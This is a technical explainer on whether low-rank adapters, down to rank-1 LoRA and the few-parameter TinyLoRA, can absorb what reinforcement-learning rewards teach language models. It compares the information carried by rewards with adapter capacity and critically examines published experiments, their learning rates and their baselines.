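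The figures for the Qwen models were still rising when training stopped. The old estimate of 2 bits per parameter therefore seems reasonable for a rank-1 adapter, while 3.6 would be too high. Tan and colleagues tested no model with more than 1.5 billion weights, so applying either estimate to Llama-3.1-8B is an extrapolation.

Per-parameter storage rose with rank in these tests, but *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) reports that lower ranks can be more efficient at storing facts. The two results may be compatible, because if the amount of data stays the same as the adapter grows, a large adapter may have unused capacity, which lowers its bits per parameter.

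At 2 bits per parameter, the rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B can hold about 5.2 million bits, 16 times the upper limit for the MATH run. At the 0.73 bits per parameter measured on Pythia-70M, it would hold 1.9 million, six times the limit. The adapter can therefore hold more information than this run provides at either estimate.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million bits would just about fill the same adapter. But its starting model had 671 billion weights, so a rank-1 adapter for it would be much larger. Tan and colleagues estimate that a rank-16 adapter on a model with 7 billion weights could hold about 80 million bits. Thinking Machines Lab predicts that a low-rank adapter could reproduce DeepSeek's results.

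### The same sum for supervised data

For supervised fine-tuning, Thinking Machines Lab estimates the information in a dataset from the training loss. Suppose one engineer wants to send the dataset to another who has the same starting model and training program. The sender compresses the first batch using the model's predictions, so a token with probability p takes −log₂ p bits. The receiver decodes the batch, and both engineers train their copies of the model on it. They then use the updated model for the next batch, and so on.

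By the end, the receiver has the whole dataset and an identical trained model. The total number of bits sent is the sum of the losses on each batch, measured before the model trains on it, or the area under the loss curve. Only the first pass through the data adds to this total, because the receiver already has every example by the second. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) uses this method to put an upper bound on the information in a model, regardless of how many parameters it has.

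Thinking Machines Lab puts the usual loss at about 1 bit per token. At that rate, 10,000 worked solutions of 800 tokens each would contain about 8 million bits, 25 times the upper limit for the MATH rewards. A rank-1 adapter that holds 5.2 million bits could not store them all word for word.

It might still learn the method they teach, because much of the 8 million bits is unpredictable detail. In the extreme case, a model that trains on a million fair coin tosses accumulates a loss of a million bits in one pass and learns nothing that helps predict the next toss. *Requential Coding* (2026) finds that this kind of estimate is much the same for random strings, images and text.

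*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) describes a rough correction that subtracts the bits the final model would still need to encode the data. Suppose the loss averages 1.05 bits per token over the 8 million tokens and ends at 1.00. The total is 8.4 million bits, of which the final model would still need 8.0 million, so it learned an estimated 0.4 million bits. In this invented example, supervised training would need about as much room as the MATH rewards. Thinking Machines Lab considers it an open question how much capacity supervised learning actually needs.

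### What the record of rewards determines

An engineer who repeats the training exactly can rebuild the final model from the list of rewards, so the total number of reward bits also limits how many final models are possible. Two episodes with right-or-wrong rewards can produce at most four models, one for each of the records 00, 01, 10 and 11, and N episodes can produce at most 2^N.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (2023) put a similar idea to practical use. At each step, its training program generates a random direction in weight space, measures how the loss changes along it, and moves the weights along it by an amount that depends on the measurement. To rebuild a fine-tuned model with 66 billion weights, an engineer needs only 20,000 two-byte measurements and the first random seed, the number from which the program generates its random directions. The measurements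 total 320,000 bits, coincidentally the same as in the MATH run. A LoRA adapter for the same model took up 38 megabytes, nearly a thousand times as much.

*ZOCheck* (2026) explains that rebuilding a model exactly in this way requires repeating every step in the original order, because small rounding differences can build up and produce a different model. Longer runs also take more work to rebuild, whereas an adapter has to produce the right behaviour without any replay.

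### What the comparison leaves open

An adapter with enough capacity for a task may still fail because it is in the wrong part of the model. For example, a model that accepts both images and text might be trained to answer written questions in French instead of English. Choosing between the two languages takes one bit. An adapter on the part of the model that processes images could store millions of bits, but it couldn't make the model answer in French because it would have no effect on a conversation without images.

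Tan and colleagues observed a limit of this kind when they attached a rank-16 adapter with 197,000 parameters to a frozen network with random weights. The adapter stored only 0.71 bits per parameter because the network's output layer was so weak that the adapter could not raise any token's probability above about 2%. When they added one trainable number that multiplied the output scores, storage rose to 3.23 bits per parameter.

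How much an adapter stores also depends on which matrices within the layers it is applied to. With about 37,000 parameters each, an adapter on the MLP matrices stored 3.06 bits per parameter and one on the attention matrices stored 2.03. Thinking Machines Lab likewise found that attention-only adapters learn less well. Researchers have also studied a related quantity, intrinsic dimension, which is the smallest number of directions in weight space that is enough to reach a good solution.

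Even if a good setting exists, training may not find it. Tan and colleagues planted secrets in a set of training questions, such as a two-digit code belonging to an invented user. They then trained the same kind of adapter, with 2.2 million parameters, using either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the information in the two-digit codes and 60% of that in eight-digit ones, so the adapter had enough capacity and was in a suitable place. GRPO stored none of it. The model produced 1,536 answers for a two-digit code that appeared 64 times in the training set, and at most ten were correct. It never produced a correct eight-digit code, so GRPO had no correct answer to reinforce.

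Adapters with more capacity can perform worse. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) describes GRPO training of Qwen3-8B on hard mathematics problems with adapters of different ranks. Accuracy was 79% at rank 1, 73% at rank 64 and only 5% at rank 128, where the adapter had 128 times as many parameters as at rank 1. Larger batches didn't help. A lack of capacity can't explain this collapse. The results come from a single random seed and one training recipe, so other settings might prevent it.

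A run with N rewards also doesn't necessarily need N bits of storage. Suppose a model solves its problems correctly but writes the answer in a sentence, while the checking program accepts only answers in a box. After a few lucky successes, the model learns to use the box. The next 10,000 rewards might still vary because some problems are hard, but if the only lasting change is the use of the box, the adapter needs to store very little. The 13-parameter adapter that Morris and colleagues trained could store a few hundred bits at most, far fewer than its rewards could have supplied.

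A reward total larger than the adapter's capacity would therefore not show that training must fail. Random strings differ from rewards because the adapter has to store every bit separately. Tan and colleagues trained the rank-1 adapter for Qwen2.5-0.5B on 3,200 random strings totaling 2.25 million bits, and after 16,000 steps it had stored only 54% of those bits.

The adapter can also store information that the reward total leaves out. In another experiment by Tan and colleagues, GRPO raised a model's accuracy on three-digit additions from 77% to 94%, using 2,000 problems and 48,000 sampled answers. The adapter stored about 57 bits specific to those problems. The model already got most of the additions right, so training repeatedly reinforced the full text of the same correct answers. The researchers point out that the one-bit limit restricts what GRPO can learn about answers the model doesn't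 produce, but doesn't stop it from memorising answers the model produces often.

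## Do rank-1 adapters match full fine-tuning in practice?

A rank-1 adapter can hold more bits than the rewards of an ordinary run can supply, but training may not use that capacity well. The direct test is to train two copies of a model on the same problems, updating only an adapter in one and all the weights in the other, and compare their accuracy. Thinking Machines Lab did this with two models and three sets of mathematics problems, and the adapters did as well as full fine-tuning even at rank 1. Some later experiments found that low ranks did worse, though most of them did not tune the learning rate separately for each method.

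### The Thinking Machines Lab experiments

The lab first trained the Llama-3.1-8B base model on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. It avoided Qwen models here because their pretraining data had already improved their math ability, which makes it harder to see what reinforcement fine-tuning adds.

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. The lab repeated the whole run at a series of learning rates for each adapter rank and for full fine-tuning. Each method does best at an intermediate rate, because a very low rate barely changes the model and a very high one makes training unstable. Adapters and full fine-tuning reached the same best final accuracy, to within the noise of the runs, and the adapters worked well over a wider range of rates.

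For a larger test, the lab trained Qwen3-8B-Base on DeepMath, a set of about 103,000 problems that are generally harder than those in MATH. It limited each answer to 8,192 tokens, which lets the model reconsider its work but lowers the scores it can reach. With the best learning rate for each setting, accuracy rose along almost the same curve for every rank and for full fine-tuning. Results were also similar on the 2024 and 2025 exams of AIME, an American mathematics competition whose problems the model had not trained on.

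With both methods, the answers grew longer during training, and the models learned to go back over earlier steps, check their results and try other approaches. The adapters therefore learned the same kind of reasoning as the fully trained model, which is a stronger result than matching its score by, say, fixing the format of the answers.

The article presents these results as graphs, with no estimate of how large a difference noise could hide. It could be several points. In *Structure Over Scale*, which used Qwen3-8B on the hardest DeepMath problems, full fine-tuning averaged 73.2% over three random seeds, with a spread of ±7.6 points. Picking the best run from a sweep also raises every method's score, because part of the best score is luck. The increase is larger for a method with many learning rates that work almost equally well, so it may slightly favour the adapters.

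### Why the learning rate decides the comparison

Thinking Machines Lab found that the best learning rate for an adapter is about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, in both supervised and reinforcement learning. If an engineer compares the two methods using the rate that suits full fine-tuning, the adapter will be behind after a few hundred steps. The engineer may conclude that the adapter has too few parameters, when it has only learned slowly because its learning rate was about a tenth of the best one.

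The figure of ten comes from observation and has no good explanation. The lab fitted a formula to supervised sweeps of 14 Llama and Qwen models and got a ratio of 9.8. When it tried to derive the ratio from theory, it got the model's width divided by 2α, where α is the constant in the adapter's scale. For Llama-3.1-8B, with a width of 4,096 and α set to 32, that would be 64. The best ratio also seems to be higher, around 15, for runs of fewer than about 100 steps. The matrix B starts at zero, so changes to A have almost no effect until B has grown, and the adapter learns faster as training goes on.

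The best learning rate varies much less among adapters of different ranks. With the usual scale of α/r, a rank-r adapter is α times the average of r rank-1 changes. At the first step, these changes all have the same expected value, so their average does too, whether r is 1 or 256. Early in training, the lab's learning curves for different ranks were so close that the lab suspected a bug was making the program ignore the rank.

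A different scale or starting point changes this relationship. Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, analysed how much one training step changes the output of a layer. In the usual arrangement, where A starts at random values and B at zero, the change is proportional to

η² × γ × r × n

where η is the learning rate, γ the adapter's scale, r its rank and n the width of the layer. To keep the change at a fixed size, η has to be proportional to 1/√(γrn). If γ is proportional to 1/r, the rank cancels out, which agrees with the lab's finding. If γ is the same at every rank, the best rate halves each time the rank quadruples. And if B starts at random values and A at zero, with a constant scale, the best rate is proportional to 1/n, as it is for full fine-tuning.

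Chen and colleagues tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K with GRPO. With the adapter's scale set to 1/r, the best learning rate was nearly the same for all ranks. When B was initialized randomly and A at zero, it was also nearly the same as the best rate for full fine-tuning. The tenfold ratio therefore depends on how the adapter is set up. Reinforcement learning was more sensitive to the learning rate than supervised learning. A poor choice substantially lowered the final reward and could make a run take two to four times as long.

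In the usual arrangement, the theory implies that the ratio between the two best learning rates grows with the square root of the model's width, so it should double for a model four times as wide. But the lab's fit showed no dependence on width. The mismatch may arise because the theory describes very large widths and ranks. Until this is resolved, a ratio of ten is a reasonable first guess for a new model, though a fair comparison still needs a learning-rate sweep.

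### Which matrices the adapter changes

The original LoRA paper recommended adapting only the attention matrices, and many researchers did so. Thinking Machines Lab found that this works considerably worse than adapting the MLP matrices. In supervised training on Llama-3.1-8B, a rank-256 attention adapter with 0.25 billion parameters did worse than a rank-128 MLP adapter with 0.24 billion. Attention-only adapters also did worse in reinforcement learning on MATH, while adapting both kinds of matrix did about as well as adapting the MLP alone.

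One possible reason comes from looking at how training on one token affects another. Write gᵢ for the gradient of the log-probability of token i, with one entry for each weight. A small training step that raises the log-probability of token j changes that of token i by approximately

η × gᵢ · gⱼ

The dot product gᵢ · gⱼ multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. If it is large and positive, making token j more likely also makes token i more likely. These dot products determine how training on one piece of text affects the model's predictions on others, at least while the weights stay close to their starting values.

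Every weight contributes one term to the sum, so the layers with the most weights tend to have the most influence. In each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the MLP matrices hold 176 million of the 218 million matrix weights, or 81%. An adapter on all the matrices roughly preserves the pattern of dot products from full fine-tuning, and learning spreads in much the same way. An attention-only adapter leaves out the MLP terms, and raising its rank doesn't restore them because the MLP matrices remain frozen.

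Concentrating the parameters in a few layers can also lower accuracy. *When Gradient Importance Lies* (2026) tested a method from supervised fine-tuning that gives a higher rank to layers with larger gradients. For Qwen2.5-1.5B trained on GSM8K with GRPO, it gave accuracy 4.5 points lower than using the same total number of parameters with equal rank in every layer. Under GRPO the layers were much closer to equally important. Layers with a high rank then received more of the gradient, so the allocation partly created the differences in importance it was supposed to follow.

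### Replications

Hugging Face published a guide to reproducing the Thinking Machines Lab results. It trained SmolLM3-3B, a model with 3 billion weights, for 500 steps on mathematics problems. A rank-1 adapter with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and full fine-tuning with a rate of 10⁻⁶ produced matching curves of average training reward. This supports the lab's finding on a different model, but Hugging Face adopted the lab's tenfold ratio between the learning rates without testing other rates, and training reward is weaker evidence than accuracy on new problems.

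Another independent reproduction, mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret*, reports that adapters can match full fine-tuning when there is little data, in both supervised and reinforcement learning. It also found that the best learning rate for adapters was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. *Tina* used LoRA to train a model with 1.5 billion weights by reinforcement learning, and the result performed competitively with other reasoning models built on the same base. Those models came from different projects, so many things besides the adapter could have affected the comparison.

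*Structure Over Scale* also supports the lab's rank-1 result, although it reports a collapse at high ranks. With the same random seed, full fine-tuning reached 77.3% and the rank-1 adapter reached 79.3%, which is a tie given the spread between seeds. The collapse at high ranks is harder to reconcile with the lab's results, because the lab used the same base model and saw no collapse at rank 128. *Structure Over Scale* used one learning rate for all ranks and made a single pass through the problems. In its runs, every method collapsed under a constant learning-rate schedule, which the lab had used without trouble, until the researchers switched to a schedule that rises briefly and then declines.

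### Much larger models

After the lab predicted that a low-rank adapter could reproduce the results of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, developers applied adapters to models several times larger than that one. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) describes a GRPO run on Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights. A rank-32 adapter raised the model's score on AIME 2024 from 13 to 23 out of 30 in twelve hours, and the score was still rising when the run ended.

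The run had 60 steps with 64 sampled answers each, or 3,840 episodes. At one bit per episode, the model received at most 3,840 bits of reward information, and it solved ten more competition problems after training. Some of the gain may have come from shorter answers, because the test capped solutions at 4,096 tokens and counted unfinished ones as wrong. Training used the same limit, so it also favored answers that finished in time.

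This result shows that adapter training works at that scale, but it is a weak test of the prediction about R1-Zero. The run was less than a thousandth as long as R1-Zero's, and LMSYS did not report full fine-tuning for comparison. Kimi K3 had also already gone through its developer's own training, whereas R1-Zero began as a base model. *Orbit Claims Single-Node RL Post-Training for Trillion-Parameter AI Models*, by xyzlabs, describes a similar engineering achievement. The research group SphereLab used its Orbit software to train adapters on several large models, which it says include DeepSeek V4-Pro, with about 1.6 trillion weights.

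### Experiments that favour higher ranks

*Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most extensive contrary evidence. The researchers compared more than twelve kinds of adapter on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's written answers. They trained it for 1,024 steps on about 17,400 mathematics problems and tested it on six benchmarks. They concluded that reinforcement learning needs a minimum number of trainable parameters, and that rank 1 falls below it.

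The averages they report for the six benchmarks don't equal the plain means of the individual scores in the same paper:

| What the researchers trained | Reported average | Mean of the six scores |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the starting model) | 40.5 | 36.6 |
| Rank-1 adapter | 40.5 | 34.5 |
| Rank-8 adapter | 42.3 | 36.3 |
| Rank-16 adapter | 43.9 | 37.8 |
| Rank-32 adapter | 42.5 | 36.6 |
| All weights | 44.9 | 38.8 |

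The trained models are in the same order in both columns, with full fine-tuning first and rank 1 last, but their gains over the starting model differ between the columns. By the plain means, the rank-1 adapter scored worse than the starting model and the rank-32 adapter scored the same.

A shortage of capacity is an unlikely explanation. The run used about 131,000 sampled answers if the batch size of 128 refers to answers, or about a million if it refers to problems with eight answers each. In the random-string tests of Tan and colleagues, a rank-1 adapter on a Qwen model of this size could store 2.3 million bits. In either case, the rewards carried too little information to fill that adapter, let alone one of rank 32.

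The learning rate is a more plausible cause of the gap between adapters and full fine-tuning. Yin and colleagues used a rate of 10⁻⁵ for every method. They also tried lower rates for the standard adapter, but no higher ones, so they could not tell whether the adapters needed a rate ten times as high. However, 10⁻⁵ was enough for the rank-1 adapter in Hugging Face's test, which used a different model.

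The learning rate explains less of the gap between ranks. The adapters used the usual α/r scale, so one rate should suit all of them fairly well, and Thinking Machines Lab found in supervised training that rank 1 needs a slightly lower rate than the others. Noise may explain part of the gap, since rank 32 scored below rank 16, and a real benefit from extra parameters would be unlikely to reverse like that. Full fine-tuning also improved this already trained model by only two to four points, so an unlucky run could erase the whole improvement. Rank 1 may still fall short even with better tuning.

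Some of their other results count against the idea that an adapter simply needs a minimum number of parameters. DoRA, a variant of LoRA that trains the size of each column of a weight matrix separately from its direction, needs only slightly more parameters than LoRA at the same rank. Its reported average was 46.6, higher than that of full fine-tuning. On a model with 7 billion weights, DoRA's advantage over LoRA nearly disappeared, with scores of 55.0 and 54.8.

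In *Plasticity vs. Rigidity*, Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti (2026) recommend an even higher rank for training on a small compute budget. They tried ranks of 8, 64 and 256 on five models with up to 1.5 billion weights, limiting each run to 24 hours on one graphics processor, which allowed roughly 300 steps. Rank 8 usually changed the models little. With a high-rank adapter, DeepScaleR-1.5B, which had already been trained with reinforcement learning, improved from 28.9% to 40.0% on AIME 2024. But two models with extensive earlier training in mathematics or reasoning got worse at rank 256 on MATH500, the test used to monitor training.

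Khan and colleagues did not train at rank 1 or fine-tune all the weights, so their study doesn't directly test the lab's claim. They also kept the learning rate and α fixed and used one seed. Their paper defines the adapter as W + BA, with no scale that depends on rank. If their training code also had no such scale, the analysis by Chen and colleagues implies that the best learning rate at rank 8 is √(256/8), or about 5.7, times the best rate at rank 256. A rate that suits rank 256 would be far too low for rank 8. If the code divided BA by the rank, as is common, this explanation would be much weaker.

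The short runs may also matter, because higher ranks seem to move a model further in a fixed number of steps. *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning* (Rottman, Tonin and colleagues, 2026) reports that in short GRPO runs on models with 1 to 3 billion weights, the trained model's probabilities differed more from the original's as rank increased. Khan and colleagues measured a related quantity, the entropy of the model's next-token choices, which for Qwen3-0.6B fell by 2% at rank 8 and by 61% at rank 256. A larger change helps a model that has a lot to learn and can damage one that is already well trained, which fits the mixed results at rank 256. One pass through Khan and colleagues' 7,000 problems, with eight answers each, would supply at most 56,000 bits of reward information, so a rank-8 adapter had ample capacity for it.

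*Structure Over Scale* provides a clear example of how much the number of updates matters. Its researchers trained a rank-8 adapter three times on the same 5,399 problems with eight answers each, about 43,000 answers in all, and changed only the batch size:

| Answers per update | Number of updates | Accuracy at rank 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 674 | 78.1% |
| 128 | 337 | 64.0% |
| 256 | 168 | 20.3% |

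The adapter's capacity and the limit on the information in the rewards were the same in every run. At the largest batch size, the rank-8 adapter was still improving steadily when training ended. Someone who saw only that run could easily have concluded that the adapter had run out of capacity, when it needed more updates.

The same study reports a less favourable result for low ranks on Enigmata, a set of logic puzzles. An ordinary LoRA adapter at rank 8, with 22 million parameters, solved 11.8% of the test puzzles, while full fine-tuning solved 19.1%. This 7.3-point gap is larger than the 4.4-point gap between rank 1 and full fine-tuning in Yin and colleagues' average scores, and it comes from a different kind of task. But QuanTA, a method that builds each weight change from several small blocks of numbers, solved 20.6% with about 35 million parameters, less than 0.5% of the model, so a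 small number of parameters was enough for this task.

The Enigmata comparison used one seed and did not tune each method separately. The rank-8 model also scored only 3.3% during training. If every puzzle had that pass rate, all eight answers in a group would be wrong 76% of the time, and the group would produce no update. A method that found a few successes sooner would then get more useful groups and could increase its lead, so the result would be sensitive to learning speed. A longer run with a tuned learning rate could narrow the gap, but we can't tell from this experiment whether it would close.

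### The adapter's starting values

Two adapters of the same rank can also give very different results because of their starting values. PiSSA and MiLoRA, two methods developed for supervised fine-tuning, start the adapter from parts of the original weight matrix. PiSSA uses the directions with the largest singular values, along which the matrix amplifies its input most, and MiLoRA uses those with the smallest. In experiments by Yin and colleagues at rank 32, ordinary LoRA averaged 42.5, MiLoRA 18.0 and PiSSA 0.2.

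Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR*, trace these failures to the size and direction of the updates. Write M for the change that one step of plain gradient descent would make to the full matrix. If the adapter's scale is 1, the same step changes BA by approximately

M AᵀA + B Bᵀ M

where ᵀ swaps the rows and columns of a matrix. In ordinary LoRA, B starts at zero and the second term vanishes. If the rows of A are also perpendicular and have length 1, AᵀA keeps the part of M that lies in r directions and removes the rest. PiSSA instead gives A and B values that include the square roots of the largest singular values. Both terms then multiply parts of the update by those singular values, so the model moves too far along its strongest directions.

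MiLoRA starts from the weakest directions, but Yin and colleagues found that its updates became concentrated in the strongest ones. Zhang and colleagues measured larger gradients and a faster drift from the original model with both PiSSA and MiLoRA. They propose starting with B at zero and A with perpendicular rows of length 1, and report that this made training stable and beat ordinary LoRA on mathematics. A lower learning rate might also have helped PiSSA by shrinking its oversized steps, but it would not correct their uneven distribution across directions.

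### Long runs and agentic tasks

The runs for which capacity can be estimated all stop well short of filling a rank-1 adapter. The estimates below assume 2 bits per parameter and at most one bit per sampled answer:

| Run | Sampled answers | Capacity at rank 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab, Llama-3.1-8B on MATH | 320,000 | 5.2 million bits |
| *Structure Over Scale*, Qwen3-8B on hard DeepMath problems | 43,000 | 5.4 million bits |
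| Yin and colleagues, 1.5-billion-weight model | 131,000 to 1.05 million | 2.3 million bits |

These experiments can show whether low-rank training works under ordinary conditions, but they provide little evidence about what happens near the limit of an adapter's capacity. Supplying 5.2 million bits to the Llama adapter would take at least 5.2 million episodes, or about 11 million at a pass rate of 10%. That is roughly as many episodes as R1-Zero's training run, or more, on a much smaller model.

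In an agentic task, a model takes many actions, such as running programs or searching files, before it gets a result. If the only reward is a right-or-wrong grade at the end, an episode with a hundred actions still supplies at most one bit, apart from anything the tools' messages reveal about the task. Long episodes also take more time to generate, so an agentic run may collect reward information more slowly than a run on short mathematics problems.

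Developers have started to use adapters for such tasks. Patronus AI's *Getting GLM-5.2 NVFP4 Post-Training Off the Ground* describes an attempt to train a model with 744 billion weights to play a level of Super Mario Bros. by reading the terrain and choosing which buttons to press. The post is mainly about engineering problems, such as fitting the model into memory and keeping training stable.

To test whether capacity limits a long run, researchers would need to train adapters of several ranks and a fully fine-tuned model on the same task, each at its own best learning rate. In the lab's supervised experiments, low-rank adapters kept up at first and then fell behind, with lower ranks falling behind sooner. The same pattern in reinforcement learning would be good evidence that the smallest adapters had run out of capacity. An adapter that lags from the first steps more likely has a poor learning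 rate or unsuitable starting values, or was applied to the wrong matrices.

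## How few parameters are enough?

For Qwen2.5-7B, even a rank-1 LoRA adapter has about 2.5 million parameters. Morris and colleagues designed an adapter, TinyLoRA, that can have as few as one parameter. With a 13-parameter TinyLoRA adapter, the model solved 91% of GSM8K problems. It is unclear how much of that score came from the training, because published scores for the untrained model range from 76% to 92%.

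### From LoRA-XS to TinyLoRA

An ordinary LoRA adapter has to learn which patterns to look for in a matrix's input and which patterns to add to its output. Bałazy, Banaei and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA-XS*, take both from the original matrix instead. They use singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into pairs of directions. Each pair has an input direction, an output direction and a singular value. An input along the input direction comes out along the output direction, multiplied by the singular value. LoRA-XS keeps the r pairs with the largest singular values and changes the matrix to

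W′ = W + UΣRVᵀ

The columns of V are the r input directions, and the columns of U are the r output directions. Σ is a diagonal matrix of the singular values. All three stay frozen, and training changes only R, an r × r matrix that sets how much of each input direction goes to each output direction.

The adapter therefore has r² parameters per matrix, however wide the matrix is. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers with seven matrices each, 196 in total, so LoRA-XS needs 784 parameters at rank 2 and 196 at rank 1. Bałazy and colleagues mainly wanted to save storage. By their estimate, a million personalised rank-16 adapters for GPT-3 would take up 144 terabytes with LoRA and 96 gigabytes with LoRA-XS.

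They chose the strongest directions because pretraining builds a matrix out of many gradient steps. If fine-tuning gradients resemble those from pretraining, they should mostly point along the matrix's strongest directions. In their tests this choice usually beat random directions, but it made little difference on a sentiment-classification task, perhaps because that task has less in common with predicting text.

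TinyLoRA replaces the r² numbers in R with a list of u multipliers:

R = v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + v_uP_u

Each P is an r × r matrix of random numbers, drawn before training and then kept fixed. Training adjusts only the multipliers v₁ to v_u.

Suppose r = 2, there is a single multiplier v, and the two largest singular values of a matrix are 10 and 8. If an input has components a and b along the corresponding input directions, the original matrix produces outputs of 10a and 8b along the matching output directions. Let P have the rows (0.5, −1.2) and (0.3, 0.8). If training sets v to 0.1, the outputs become 10.5a − 1.2b and 0.24a + 8.64b. Training this one number changes how the matrix responds to the two input directions it amplifies most, but only in proportions that P fixed in advance.

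Several matrices can also share a multiplier, which lowers the count further:

| Adapter for Qwen2.5-7B | What training can change | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (full fine-tuning) | Every weight | 7.6 billion |
| LoRA, rank 1 | A row and a column for each matrix | 2.5 million |
| LoRA-XS, rank 2 | Four numbers for each matrix | 784 |
| TinyLoRA, no sharing | One number for each matrix | 196 |
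| TinyLoRA, groups of up to 16 matrices | One number for each group | 13 |
| TinyLoRA, full sharing | One number for the whole model | 1 |

The group size of 16 is an inference from the counts. Dividing 196 matrices into groups of 16 gives 13 groups, the last one incomplete. The same rule gives 16 groups for the 252 matrices of Qwen2.5-3B, which matches the 16-parameter adapter Morris and colleagues report for that model.

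They chose the design by testing models with 3 billion weights. Raising r from 1 to 2 helped a little, but higher values hurt, so they used r = 2 in the main experiments. They advise cutting the number of multipliers per matrix to one before sharing multipliers between matrices. Sharing worked better between matrices at a similar depth than between matrices of the same type, such as all the query matrices.

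### Scores on grade-school problems

Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a version that its developer had already tuned to follow instructions, on the 7,500 training problems in GSM8K. They used GRPO with a reward for an exactly matching answer, sampled four answers to each problem and went through the problems three times. For every adapter size they tried seven learning rates, averaged the results over three random seeds and kept the best rate. They also trained adapters of different sizes by supervised fine-tuning:

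| Trainable parameters | Reinforcement fine-tuning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% |
| 1 | about 80% | |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

The 120-parameter adapter achieved 95% of the improvement from full fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning needed 100 to 1,000 times as many parameters as reinforcement fine-tuning to reach the same scores, and worked best with at least a million.

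Training even a single parameter can improve accuracy. Changing the one multiplier moves the model's weights along a random line through their original values. Unless accuracy is exactly flat at the starting point, it rises in one direction along the line and falls in the other, so training only has to find the right direction and a suitable distance. The rise may be small, however, so a 15-point gain from 13 such multipliers would still be surprising.

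### Harder problems

For a second set of runs, Morris and colleagues trained on 8,523 harder problems, with eight answers each, and tested the models on six sets of mathematics problems. These are the average scores they list for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Trainable parameters | Average of six tests | Share of the full fine-tuning gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.3 | |
| 13 | 50.1 | 66% |
| 49 | 49.6 | 62% |
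| 196 | 53.2 | 87% |
| 392 | 54.4 | 95% |
| 100,352 | 54.6 | 96% |
| All | 55.2 | 100% |

Most of the improvement comes with the first few hundred parameters, and using 256 times as many adds almost nothing. But the averages are fairly noisy. Nearly two thirds of the gain at 13 parameters comes from two competition tests, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, which have only 70 problems between them. On AIME, the score rose from 3.3% to 16%, or from one problem out of 30 to about five.

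### Three scores for the untrained model

In the GSM8K experiment the untrained model scored 76%, but in the results for the six tests its GSM8K score is 88.2%. The model's developer gives a third figure, 91.6%, in *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024). The choice of baseline determines how much 13 parameters seem to have achieved:

| Untrained score | Score with 13 parameters | Gain | Share of errors removed |
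|---|---|---|---|
| 76% (GSM8K experiment) | 91% | 15 points | 63% |
| 88.2% (six tests) | 91.8% | 3.6 points | 31% |
| 91.6% (developer's own test) | 91% to 91.8% | about 0 | almost none |

GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so a score near 91% has a standard error of about 0.8 points. A gain of 3.6 points is probably real, but it is a quarter of the gain in the headline result.

The 88.2% figure seems to belong to a different model. Morris and colleagues took their untrained and full fine-tuning scores from *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), and all six scores match in both cases. But *SimpleRL-Zoo* lists them for the base model, Qwen2.5-7B, which has had no instruction tuning. Either Morris and colleagues also trained the base model in these runs and mislabelled it, or they compared adapters on the Instruct model with a baseline from the base model. In the second case, some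 of the rise from 40.3 to 50.1 would be due to the developer's instruction tuning. The developer reported 75.5% for the Instruct model on the MATH test, slightly higher than the 13-parameter model's 74.6% on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset.

The origin of the 76% is harder to trace. An unsuitable prompt can lower a model's score, and so can a checker that rejects correct answers in an unexpected format. If either happened here, the adapter may have learned mostly to present answers in the expected format. The results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct contain a similar discrepancy. With about 100 trained parameters, the model averaged 74% on GSM8K in one experiment, below the 76.0% listed elsewhere for the same model without training. The two experiments probably measured accuracy differently.

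### An independent test

In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) tested TinyLoRA on ten models, using the same evaluation program for all. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had little to gain in these tests at any adapter size, and even an ordinary LoRA adapter added only 2.9 points. This makes it more likely that the 15-point gain depended on how Morris and colleagues measured the untrained model.

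Models without instruction tuning improved much more. These are the gains on MATH-500 from GRPO training:

| Trainable parameters | Qwen2.5-7B (base) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (TinyLoRA) | 6.9 points | 8.5 points |
| 256 (TinyLoRA) | 16.9 points | 21.7 points |
| 81 million (LoRA, rank 32) | 28.5 points | 30.4 points |

So the central finding, that a handful of parameters can produce a clear improvement, holds up for these models. But the adapters fell further short of the best result than in the original experiments. On the base model, 256 parameters gave 59% of the gain from rank-32 LoRA, whereas Morris and colleagues reported 87% of the full fine-tuning gain with 196. Kulkarni and colleagues limited answers to 1,024 tokens, set the learning rate by a formula, and made all the matrices share the same multipliers, which Morris and colleagues had found to use parameters less effectively.

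Bhaskar Krishnamachari's *TinyLoRA Public Research Pack* contains code for repeating the 13-parameter experiment but no scores. The code uses a simplified form of GRPO, and its quick setting trains on only 64 problems.

### 208 bits and 90,000 rewards

Thirteen parameters at 16 bits each occupy 208 bits, or 26 bytes. The GSM8K run had 7,500 problems, four answers to each and three passes through the data, so its rewards could supply up to 90,000 bits, 433 times what the adapter can hold. If each group of four answers supplies at most 2.3 bits, because the answers share one correct result, the limit falls to about 52,000 bits, still far more than the adapter can hold. The upper limit for the run on harder problems is about 205,000 bits.

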